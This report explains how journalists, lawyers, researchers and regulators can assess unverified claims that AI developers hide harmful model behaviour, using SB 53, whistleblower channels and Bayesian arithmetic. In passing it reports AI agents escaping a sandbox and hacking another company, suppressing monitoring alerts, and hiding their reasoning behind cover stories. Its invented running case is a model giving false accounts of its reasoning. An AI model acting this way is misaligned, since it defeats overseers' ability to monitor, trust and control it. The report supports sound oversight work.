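# How to assess unverified claims that an AI developer is concealing harmful behaviour

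## What a claim of concealment is and who can check it

A claim of concealment is an allegation that an AI developer knows of harmful conduct by its models or managers and is hiding it from people entitled to know. Such claims are hard to check because the developer usually holds the evidence that would settle them, and outsiders have to ask for it. The developer keeps the logs that record each step a model took in a test, stores its managers' messages on its own servers, and decides who may use its unreleased models.

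California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran into this difficulty in 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena for information at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI officials told his office of more than 80 occasions on which the company lost control of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) during testing. He also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and responded to the subpoenas with blog posts, public information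 and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

These allegations are unproven. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Both accounts could be largely true, since a company can publish a great deal about one incident and still withhold the list of others. Bonta had legal powers that no reporter or academic has, yet according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), his complaint called the true extent of the violations unknown and blamed OpenAI's lack of transparency.

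Outsiders lacked information about AI companies before the lawsuit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry and listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the areas where outsiders know too little. It recommended protecting whistleblowers and independent evaluators. California then passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, a transparency law for the most powerful models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that under SB 53 the state trusts companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, and government bodies verify what they disclose. But an official can verify a disclosure only against other information, and if a company has left something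 out, an insider's claim may be the first hint of it.

### Three kinds of claim

To claim concealment is to assert both that something harmful happened and that someone who knew about it kept it from people entitled to know. Evidence for the first assertion may not support the second. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. That behaviour is worrying, but the company disclosed it, so an accuser would need to show that OpenAI knew more than it reported, or knew it much earlier, to establish concealment.

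Some claims allege that a developer is hiding a model's harmful behaviour. Experiments can help check these claims if someone outside the developer has access to the model, but the developer's own test logs help more.

In other cases the harmful conduct is the managers' own, and experiments on a model can't provide evidence about it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that in July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI insisted that its policy had never barred such disclosures. The evidence in such a dispute comes from contracts, messages and witnesses, and anyone with a copy of the agreement can at least compare its wording with the company's account.

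A third type of claim is that the developer reported an incident late or not at all. These claims depend on definitions and dates. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow enough that a serious break-in that injures nobody could fall outside it. It covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer.

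The 15 days also start when the company discovers the incident, and often only its own records show when that was. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The disclosure followed a review of model activity. Outsiders can't tell whether a company making such a disclosure has just found an old incident or has known about it for months.

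### Unverified, false and unverifiable

A claim is unverified until someone has checked it well enough to settle whether it is true, so an unverified claim may be true or false. People easily mistake "unverified" for "false", especially when a company replies that an allegation is "unverified" and lets listeners conclude that it is false. Bonta's allegation about the withheld list of incidents was unverified on the day he filed it, whether or not it was true.

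A claim is unverifiable when an assessor (anyone who must judge the claim) could not settle it with any access they have or can get. Whether a claim is unverifiable therefore depends on who assesses it and when. A university researcher cannot verify a statement about a model that exists only inside a company, but a regulator with the power to demand the test logs might. If the company later releases the model, the researcher can test it too, although the released version may differ from the one in the allegation. A developer that redacts a document it publishes under SB 53 must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an official who investigates later may still find it. If somebody has deleted the only logs, the claim may be permanently unverifiable for everyone.

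At the other extreme, anyone can check some accusations using public information. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made such an accusation in September 2026. It said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had not done so. A reader can look up the commitment and search for the assessments. Whether their absence breaks the law is a harder question, but a reader can start investigating it without leaked information.

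### Four kinds of assessor

This report refers to four kinds of assessor. A recipient is a person or body that takes in a whistleblower's report, such as a support organisation or a lawyer. Journalists and regulators are also recipients when a whistleblower comes straight to them, but they have their own rows because they can find things out in other ways.

| Assessor | Can see | Can compel | Answers to |
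|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient (support organisation, lawyer) | What the whistleblower brings, and often who the whistleblower is | Nothing | The whistleblower; for a lawyer, professional rules as well |
| Journalist | Documents and people willing to talk, inside several companies if need be | Nothing | Editors, readers and, if sued, a court |
| Researcher | Released models and public documents; anything more by agreement with the developer | Nothing | Peers, funders and the terms of any access agreement |
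| Regulator | Confidential filings and whatever its legal orders produce | Information, within its legal powers | Courts, legislators and sometimes voters |

Recipients can usually examine the accuser closely, but not the accused. They can write to a company, but it doesn't have to cooperate. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, told Transformer that one AI company had responded to his group's campaign for openness about internal reporting channels with a cease-and-desist letter. The same article argues that insiders should still be taken seriously, because their reports are probably the only way for the public, or even regulators, to learn whether a company applies its voluntary safety standards, and because many dangers could arise before a model's release.

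Journalists can put one person's story to several others, which a lawyer bound to a single client often cannot. They also tend to hear it late. A journalist who covered Edward Snowden's documents for the Guardian writes in Transformer that almost all the whistleblowers he has dealt with first tried an official channel and failed. Such a source may be angry, but may also have records of earlier complaints that a reporter can ask to see. SB 53's protection for staff who work on the gravest risks covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority and certain people inside the company, but not to the press. A source who goes to a reporter therefore has more reason to stay anonymous, which leaves readers with less to check.

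Researchers can run an outside test, which is an experiment that requires only ordinary access to a model. It provides good evidence about the model tested but poor evidence about any other. Evaluators hired by a developer see more, but have little protection if they report what they see. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the statute does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making a report or taking part in a government investigation, and it excludes contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety testing.

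Only regulators can compel a developer to do anything, and their powers have gaps. In the Institute for Law & AI's reading, the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A subpoena does not mean that investigators have found a violation, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A company can also give an incomplete answer and wait for a judge to intervene. When Bonta sued after subpoenaing OpenAI, his office said that the company had still not answered its "detailed questions" and asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered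 the public* (2026).

### How evidence changes the odds

An assessor usually gets evidence in pieces, such as a leaked message, then a refusal to comment, then perhaps another witness, and has to decide how far each should shift the judgement. The assessor can calculate this with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that is easiest to use with odds. Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

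The rule needs two inputs. The starting probability is how likely the assessor judges the claim to be before counting the evidence particular to it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

For a claim C and evidence E, in symbols:

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

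P(C | E) equals P(C) × P(E | C) divided by P(E), and P(not C | E) equals P(not C) × P(E | not C) divided by P(E). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E). The assessor therefore has to estimate how probable the evidence is under C and under not C, but not how probable it is overall.

Suppose the starting probability is 20% and the developer declines to comment. Suppose developers that are concealing something decline 90% of the time, and innocent ones decline 60% of the time on their lawyers' advice. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of about 27%, so declining to comment is only weak evidence for the claim. Suppose a second employee, whom the assessor approached separately, then describes the same meeting in matching detail. If that would happen 40% of the time when the claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false, the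 likelihood ratio is 8, the odds rise to 3, and the probability is 75%.

The second step is sound only if the two employees did not share a source. When the second one heard the story from the first, a matching account is nearly as likely if the story is false as if it is true, so the ratio drops towards 1 and the probability stays near 27%. A claim may be false because the accuser is lying or because of an honest mistake, such as misreading a log or not knowing that the company reported the matter through another channel. The chance of seeing the evidence "if the claim is false" is an average over all these possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is.

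The same arithmetic shows why an unverified claim can remain quite probable. A search of public sources for signs that an unreleased model misbehaves might find nothing 98% of the time if the claim is true and every time if it is false. The ratio is 0.98, so finding nothing lowers a probability of 20% only to 19.7%.

### The running case

The example used here and in later sections is an invented claim with illustrative numbers. An insider works on safety testing at a large AI developer in California, which uses a new model internally but has not released it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read that text to catch dangerous plans. The insider says that in safety tests this model gave false accounts of how it reached its answers. The insider also says that managers knew, and that the company left the finding out of a legally required report. The allegation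 about false reasoning resembles a real one. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or supply a cover story.

Who can check the claim depends on which report the insider means. Under SB 53, a developer publishes a transparency report when it makes a new model available to others, so none is due yet for this model. But a large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of such models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. A large developer is one with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need them, and they are exempt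 from the public records law, so journalists and university researchers cannot read them to look for the gap.

The insider would also have difficulty calling the finding an unreported incident, because the definition of a critical safety incident excludes deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If the testers designed their tests to provoke false accounts, the 15-day deadline never applied. The insider has a stronger legal basis in SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Managers who honestly and reasonably thought the finding trivial may have broken no rule by leaving it out. The insider's claim depends heavily on what those managers knew and believed when they approved the summary, which a researcher might not learn even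 from a year of testing the model.

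## Receiving a report and deciding which reports to pursue

In the running case, whom the insider tells first affects which laws protect them and whether the recipient can act on the claim. An insider who starts with a journalist can still go to the attorney general afterwards, but by then the employer may have a lawful reason to dismiss them.

Before asking about the model, a recipient should ask who employs the insider and where, what they have signed, whom they have told, and whether they are writing from a work device. With those answers, the recipient can suggest a better channel before learning anything the insider had no right to share. An insider who isn't sure a finding matters can also put an anonymised question to outside experts through Third Opinion, a service built for that purpose.

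### The channels open in late 2026

| Channel | Whom the law protects | What happens to a report |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | In California, employees who report a suspected breach of the law; under SB 53, also risk staff who report a grave danger | The company investigates itself; a large developer must send risk staff who report monthly updates |
| California attorney general | The same two groups | Officials may investigate, issue subpoenas and sue, but SB 53 sets no deadline for a reply |
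| EU AI Office | People who learn of a breach of the EU's AI Act through their work, including contractors and former staff | Officials read it and can put questions to an anonymous sender |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Employees who report a possible breach of US securities law | Staff may open an investigation, and the SEC may later pay an award |
| Press | In the US, usually nobody; in the EU, people who meet certain conditions | A reporter checks it and may publish |

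An internal report is the quickest way to reach the people who hold the logs. The Information reported that OpenAI had updated its whistleblower complaints policy after Anthropic took similar steps, although both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Internal reporting is obviously weak when the company is accused of hiding things. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to accept anonymous reports from risk staff and to tell their directors and officers about them every quarter, except anyone a report accuses.

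An internal report can help an assessor later even if managers ignore it, because a dated copy shows that the company knew of the allegation from that day. But managers also learn from the report that somebody is unhappy, and if a news story appears a month later, they will know where to start looking for its source.

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* ranks section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important law protecting employees of the leading AI companies. The section protects workers in California who report a breach of any law or regulation to the government or inside their company, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 53 extends protection to reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only for employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks. These employees need reasonable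 cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right.

The insider in the running case tests models for safety and so probably belongs to this group. Because the claim also alleges a breach of SB 53, a lawyer would probably send the insider to the attorney general. A colleague in finance who saw the same messages would have to rely on section 1102.5, and a contractor might have no protection.

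No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, so The Information's statement that federal rules forbid companies to retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing is too broad. Congress has instead protected particular groups, such as railway workers and people who handle food. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in 2025, would protect whistleblowers in the AI industry.

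Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security, even if their employer has broken no law. Employers could not remove this protection by contract. It would cover reports to officials and within the company, but not to the press or watchdog groups. In mid-2025 the bill was before both houses of Congress. Bullock and Arnold thought it as likely to pass as any AI measure, but warned that federal bills seldom pass easily. An insider should treat it as a proposal unless a lawyer confirms that it has become law.

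The SEC is a suitable channel if the concealment misled investors. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reports that the agency is examining what AI companies disclose, as investors worry about a possible bubble. The SEC might be interested if an insider can show that a developer hid a dangerous finding while selling shares, but probably not if the insider can show only that a summary for a state office was incomplete.

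The SEC does have two advantages. First, it prohibits the use of confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it, and it brought a record 11 actions under that rule in fiscal year 2024, according to Arnold & Porter's *Top Takeaways From the Annual Report on the SEC’s Whistleblower Program* (2024). Second, it pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their tips lead to sanctions of more than $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A whistleblower with a lawyer can apply for an award anonymously.

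The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports and gives the sender a secure inbox, so officials can ask questions without learning the sender's identity. The EU Whistleblower Directive has legally protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. National authorities that receive a report must acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

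Unlike SB 53, the directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But its value to an employee in San Francisco is doubtful. A European court may have no authority over a Californian employment contract, and the AI Act's duties apply mainly to models offered in the EU, where the model in the running case is not offered.

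Many insiders still go to reporters. *Anonymous Sources*, a report by AIWI, the whistleblowing initiative that Koch founded, covers 30 selected anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026. Sixteen concerned AI safety, and in most cases the press was the main route to the public. The press's prominence partly reflects which cases AIWI could find, since an anonymous report that stayed with a regulator would leave no public record for AIWI to list.

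Some of the disclosures had clear effects. After Reuters described an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children, Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it. However, a reporter can protect a source only by keeping the source's name secret. California's shield law helps reporters do that in court, but it doesn't stop an employer from working out the name.

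### How sources get exposed

An employer can often find a source without any help from the recipient. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's Slack messages, email and documents. According to AIWI's account of the story, staff gave it published news articles, and it compared them with internal communications to identify who had access to the leaked information. The story is thinly supported because it relies on one anonymous person, but the method is plausible and a large AI company would have everything it needs to use it. A recipient should assume that any developer could do the same.

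Such a search looks for people who knew every detail in the article. Suppose that in the running case 60 employees could open the test transcripts, nine attended a meeting about them, and three did both. If the article mentions only the transcripts, any of the 60 could be the source. If it also describes the meeting, only three could be, and a phrase copied from a message that only one of the three received identifies the source. The recipient should go through the details with the insider and ask how many people knew each one, and then how many knew all of them.

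Checking a story can expose its source too. In 2017 a news outlet showed the US government a copy of a leaked National Security Agency report to verify it. According to the FBI's affidavit, creases in the copy suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out. An audit found that six people had printed it, and one of them, a contractor called Reality Winner, had email contact with the outlet from her work computer. A recipient who must ask a company about a document can paraphrase it and withhold page images, file names and exact times.

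As few people as possible in the recipient's organisation should know the insider's name. One person can keep it separate from the case file, which identifies the insider only by a number. The recipient and the insider should communicate on the insider's own devices, outside working hours and off the office network. The recipient should also ask whether the insider has complained before, because managers will first suspect someone who has, even if somebody else talked.

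### Taking the report down

Insiders should get legal advice before sharing any confidential document. The Signals Network, a whistleblower support group that AIWI quotes, advises them to see a lawyer as early as possible, whether or not they plan to give their names. One reason is the immunity in the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. The Institute for Law & AI explains that it protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law.

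The immunity may not apply if an insider emails a test log to a reporter or a caseworker at a support organisation, because reporters and most caseworkers are neither officials nor lawyers. Reporters and caseworkers should tell the insider in their first reply not to send documents, and should help find a lawyer who can hold the documents. The immunity also depends on a suspected breach of the law, so it may not cover a document about a danger that breaks no law, even if a lawyer holds it.

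The insider may not need to hand over any documents. The SEC describes a whistleblower who identified key witnesses and documents and helped its staff prepare subpoenas. In the running case, the insider's lawyer could give the attorney general's office the date of the tests, the name of the log and the names of the managers who discussed it. The office could then demand the records from the company, which would find it hard to dispute where they came from. If the company handed over an incomplete set, officials would know what was missing.

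When a document arrives, the recipient should leave the original untouched and work on a copy. A digital file often records who created it and when, which can help expose a forgery, but saving the file again may change this information. The recipient should also calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters even one character of the file. If calculating the hash again a year later gives the same code, nobody has changed the file since it arrived, though it may have been forged before then.

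The details that help to authenticate a file may also identify the person who copied it. The original should therefore stay with the lawyer, while experts and editors see a copy with those details removed. A recipient should not ask the insider to go back for more material, because the company's access logs will record it. Delay is also risky. The SEC reduced eight awards in fiscal year 2025 because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long, and it urges people to report promptly partly because evidence becomes harder to obtain.

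The recipient should let the insider tell the whole story once without interruption, then go back through it and ask of each statement, "How do you know?" Some of the answers will be things that the insider saw, some will be things that other people said, and the rest will be conclusions. Suppose that in the running case the answers are these:

- The insider read 12 transcripts in which the model's account of how it had reached an answer contradicted its written reasoning.
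- A colleague told the insider that two managers had discussed the transcripts.
- The insider saw a draft of the company's summary for the state, found nothing about the transcripts in it, and concluded that the managers had decided to hide them.

The insider has direct knowledge of the model's behaviour but only second-hand knowledge of what the managers knew. The conclusion that managers hid the finding is weaker still, because somebody may have added it after the draft. If the recipient had written only "managers knew and left it out", nobody reading the file would have known to look for the colleague or get the final summary.

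News stories often blur this distinction. A 2025 story reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. AIWI attributes the story to eight people "familiar with" the testing process, one of whom had tested the company's o3 model. The other seven may have run tests themselves or only heard about them, and a reader can't tell which. The SEC applies a stricter standard to whistleblower awards, refusing them if the information didn't come from the claimant's own knowledge or analysis.

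### Sorting when there are too many reports

A small support organisation can't give every report this much attention. The SEC's figures show how many reports a well-known channel can attract. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that the SEC received about 26,000 tips and filed 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Many of those actions will have had nothing to do with a tip. The SEC also awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers that year, more than double the previous year's awards according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

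A few people can send a large share of the reports. Of the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000, or 44%, came from two individuals. The same pair had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding their tips, the SEC received about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* Arnold & Porter concluded at the time that the number of tips had probably peaked. But in 2025 everyone else sent about 15,000, over a third more than in the previous year.

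The SEC's rule against frivolous filers does little about this. It lets the agency permanently bar anyone who makes three or more award claims that it finds frivolous or that have no plausible connection to the case. The SEC barred five claimants in fiscal year 2025. The rule counts award claims rather than tips, so a person who sends thousands of tips and never claims an award doesn't trigger it.

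A smaller recipient can keep all of a sender's messages in one file, so 12,000 tips from two senders become two files. Somebody should still check new messages for new facts, because a person who has been wrong many times may later see something real.

AI may be increasing the number of reports, although the evidence from 2026 is lawyers' impressions rather than counts. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) reports that whistleblowers increasingly use AI to search public data for possible cases under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government. Experts told Bantz that the resulting flood of complaints exposes more companies to potentially false allegations. In *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026), whistleblower lawyers say that AI is leading to a surge of tips, and that some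 may eventually produce "compelling" cases. But the SEC's total fell slightly in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a large surge there unless the two repeat filers sent far fewer tips and other people made up the difference.

A tip written by a chatbot may still be true. An honest insider may use one to write clearer English or to disguise a recognisable style, though using the employer's own chatbot could expose them. Fluent prose used to be weak evidence that the sender had made some effort, but it is no longer much use to a screener.

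To decide which reports to pursue, a recipient can ask whether the sender could have known about the alleged behaviour, whether the report names something an assessor could check, such as a test, a date or a meeting, and how serious the harm would be. AI can help the recipient sort reports, and the SEC (2026) now uses it for jobs such as reviewing documents and detecting anomalies. But a report that accuses a developer shouldn't pass through that developer's model, and a model that runs on the recipient's own computers is safer than any outside service.

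### Which mistakes to reduce

Suppose that a recipient gets 400 tips in a year and that 5% of them, or 20, are sound. Its screening passes 80% of the sound tips and 10% of the unsound ones:

- sound tips that pass: 20 × 0.80 = 16
- unsound tips that pass: 380 × 0.10 = 38
- share of passing tips that are sound: 16 / (16 + 38) = 16/54, or about 30%

The screen has raised the chance that a tip is sound from 5% to 30%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since passing has a likelihood ratio of 80/10, or 8, which raises the odds from 1/19 to 8/19. Most of the tips that passed are still unsound, and 4 of the 346 rejected tips were sound.

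The recipient can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. It can also briefly review the rejected tips a second time. In the last row of this table, the recipient then accepts half of the rejected tips that were sound and 5% of those that were unsound.

| Screening | Tips that pass | Sound tips among them | Sound tips lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: passes 80% of sound, 10% of unsound | 54 | 16 (30%) | 4 |
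| Stricter: passes 60% of sound, 5% of unsound | 31 | 12 (39%) | 8 |
| Looser: passes 95% of sound, 30% of unsound | 133 | 19 (14%) | 1 |
| Original plus a second look | 73 | 18 (25%) | 2 |

At this stage the recipient should usually be more concerned about rejecting a sound tip than about passing an unsound one. The next check will probably catch an unsound tip, and as long as the work stays confidential, pursuing it mainly uses staff time. A sound tip that is rejected may never be reconsidered. The insider may conclude that nobody is interested and give up, or take the story to somebody less careful.

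A second report may not arrive. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge that whistleblower programmes are ready for use but that their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If only five people know about a concealed test result, only one of them may ever report it.

Staff time still limits how many tips a recipient can check properly. The looser screen finds three more sound tips than the original but requires 79 more full checks, about 26 for each extra sound tip. A recipient with enough staff for 60 checks would have to rush all 133, and could lose more sound tips through careless checking than the looser screen had saved. The second look takes about 10 extra full checks for each sound tip it rescues, plus a few minutes on each rejected tip.

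How many tips a recipient should check depends on the harm alleged. Checking all 346 rejected tips in full would take about 87 checks for each sound one, which makes sense only if missing a sound tip is more than 87 times as bad as the effort of making one check. That might be true of a claim that a developer is hiding a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, but it is hardly true of a claim that a company filed a minor report two days late. A recipient can therefore use the looser screen for the gravest allegations and the original one for the rest.

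A large number of machine-written tips would make screening harder. If 400 more tips arrived, all unsound, the original screen would pass 94 tips in total, 17% of them sound. If fluent writing also doubled the share of unsound tips that got through, to 20%, the screen would pass 172, only 9% of them sound. The recipient could tighten the screen, but would then reject more tips from honest insiders. Asking each sender for one checkable fact that isn't public would do less harm, if the insider can supply it without revealing a trade secret or their name.

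## Stating the claim precisely and setting a starting probability

Once a tip has passed screening, the recipient has to turn the insider's story into statements that someone could check. "The company is covering up a dangerous model" is too vague, because the company can dispute what "dangerous" means and the accuser can avoid being proved wrong by changing what the claim covers. In the running case, the insider has made several claims at once, about the model, the managers and the summary for the state.

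### Splitting the claim into parts

A claim of concealment usually has four parts:

- behaviour: what the model or the managers did
- knowledge: who knew about it, and from what date
- omission: what those people failed to disclose, and to whom
- duty: why the person or body they didn't tell was entitled to know

Each part of the claim needs names and dates. "Managers knew" becomes "two named managers knew of the transcripts before the company sent its summary". The date matters because managers who first heard of the transcripts a week later can't have deliberately left them out of the summary, although they may then have had to correct it.

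Before looking at any more evidence, the assessor should write down what they expect to find if each part is true and if it is false. For the running case, the list might look like this:

| Part | Statement | Expected if true | Expected if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | In tests, the model repeatedly gave accounts of its answers that contradicted its written reasoning | The test log contains the 12 transcripts, and other testers read them the same way | Other testers see no contradiction, or a software fault paired answers with the wrong reasoning |
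| Knowledge | Two named managers knew of the transcripts before the company sent its summary | Messages or meeting notes from before that date mention the transcripts | The managers met about something else, or met afterwards |
| Omission | The managers left the finding out of the final summary although they saw that it mattered | The final summary lacks the finding, and somebody's message discusses leaving it out | The final summary reports the finding in other words, or the managers had honestly judged it trivial |
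| Duty | SB 53 required the company to include the finding | The tests formed part of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The tests belonged to a project that the summary didn't have to cover |

Without such a list, an assessor can read almost any outcome as support for the claim. If the company refuses to comment, it looks guilty. If it answers in detail, a suspicious assessor may think that a guilty company would do that too. But both outcomes can't raise the probability of the claim. For a claim C and a possible piece of evidence E, the starting probability has to equal the average of the two probabilities that the assessor might end up with:

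P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E)

If a claim has a starting probability of 10% and, as before, 90% of concealing developers decline to comment, against 60% of innocent ones, a refusal raises the probability to 14.3% and a full answer lowers it to 2.7%. The chance of a refusal is 63%, so the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, equals the starting probability (0.63 × 14.3% + 0.37 × 2.7% = 10%). An assessor who would count a refusal against the company must therefore be ready to count a full answer in its favour.

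The assessor can also use the list to identify checks that aren't worth making. If the assessor would expect the company's lawyers to ask for more time whether the claim is true or false, such a request isn't evidence either way.

### When the accuser gives few particulars

Some accusers don't supply enough detail to fill in a list like this. In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about the risks of AI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the charges felt thin and that the signatories failed to connect their worries to particular products and decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the letter, made one specific complaint in the New York Times' story about it.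 He said that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, but Microsoft denied it.

The signatories reply that the agreements they had signed kept them from saying more. Platformer accepted this as a possible explanation and noted that OpenAI had said it was removing some of the more onerous terms after Vox reported on them the month before. The reply is fair, because people under such agreements would probably be vague whether or not their worries were justified. Vagueness therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and shouldn't count for or against them. An assessor with only the letter would have had to leave the claim near its starting probability and ask whether a signatory could lawfully give details through a lawyer or to a regulator.

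Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was also hard to check as worded, because it described what some employees believed, which would be true even if those employees were mistaken. When the complaint is rewritten as separate statements, it turns out to have been a good lead.

Evidence of a test in India had been public for 18 months. Fortune (2023) reported that a user there had complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that a chatbot called Sydney had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed in February 2023 that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the Indian test or what it might have learned from it. None of this established which model Sydney ran on, or whether anyone had approved the test.

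Microsoft changed its account of whether its tests in India involved GPT-4. According to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, in the regional Indian outlet Madhyamam, a Microsoft spokesman told the New York Times that they had not, and the company later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam says the confirmation followed a New Yorker investigation, published in April 2026, that drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. That would be 22 months after Kokotajlo's complaint, but the date comes from one outlet and the real wait may have been shorter. The New Yorker also reported that the test had bypassed a safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly, and that OpenAI had advised against it.

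The part of the claim about knowledge is less clear. Madhyamam reports that nobody disclosed the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time. But *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had "neglected to mention" the release during many hours of briefing with his board. One member, Tasha McCauley, learned of it only when an employee pulled her aside as she left. Altman could only have neglected to mention the test if he already knew about it. The two accounts are consistent if he found out after the test began and before the briefing, so an assessor would need the date he found out, which Microsoft's confirmation about the model doesn't include.

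### Numbers for the running case

The assessor next estimates how likely each part of the running case is, assuming the earlier parts are true. The numbers are illustrative.

The assessor thinks about half of the safety testers who report something like this have interpreted the model's behaviour correctly, and so puts behaviour at 0.5. If the model did behave this way, the managers probably heard about it, since testers normally pass on strange results, but the finding may still have been waiting for review, so the assessor puts knowledge at 0.6. If the managers knew, they may still have added the finding after the insider saw the draft, or honestly thought it trivial, so the assessor puts omission at one third. A lawyer has advised that, if all this is true, SB 53 required the company to include the finding, so the assessor treats the duty as settled for now.

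With B for behaviour, K for knowledge and O for omission:

P(B and K and O) = P(B) × P(K | B) × P(O | B and K) = 0.5 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.10

The starting probability of the whole claim is 10%. If the lawyer had been only 70% sure about the duty, it would be 7%.

These estimates leave out the 12 transcripts, the colleague's story and the draft summary. Those items are evidence specific to this claim, and the assessor will give them likelihood ratios later. The estimates already account for the accusation itself, because they concern claims of this kind, so the assessor would count it twice by treating it as further evidence.

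If a researcher proves only that the behaviour occurs, the first factor becomes 1, and the probability of the whole claim rises to just 0.6 × 1/3, or 20%.

| What somebody has proved | Probability of the whole claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Behaviour | 20% |
| Behaviour and knowledge | 33% |
| Behaviour, knowledge and omission | 100% |

Bayes' rule gives the same 20%. The behaviour is certain to be real if the whole claim is true, and has a probability of (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.44, of being real if the whole claim is false. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.44, or about 2.25, which raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/4.

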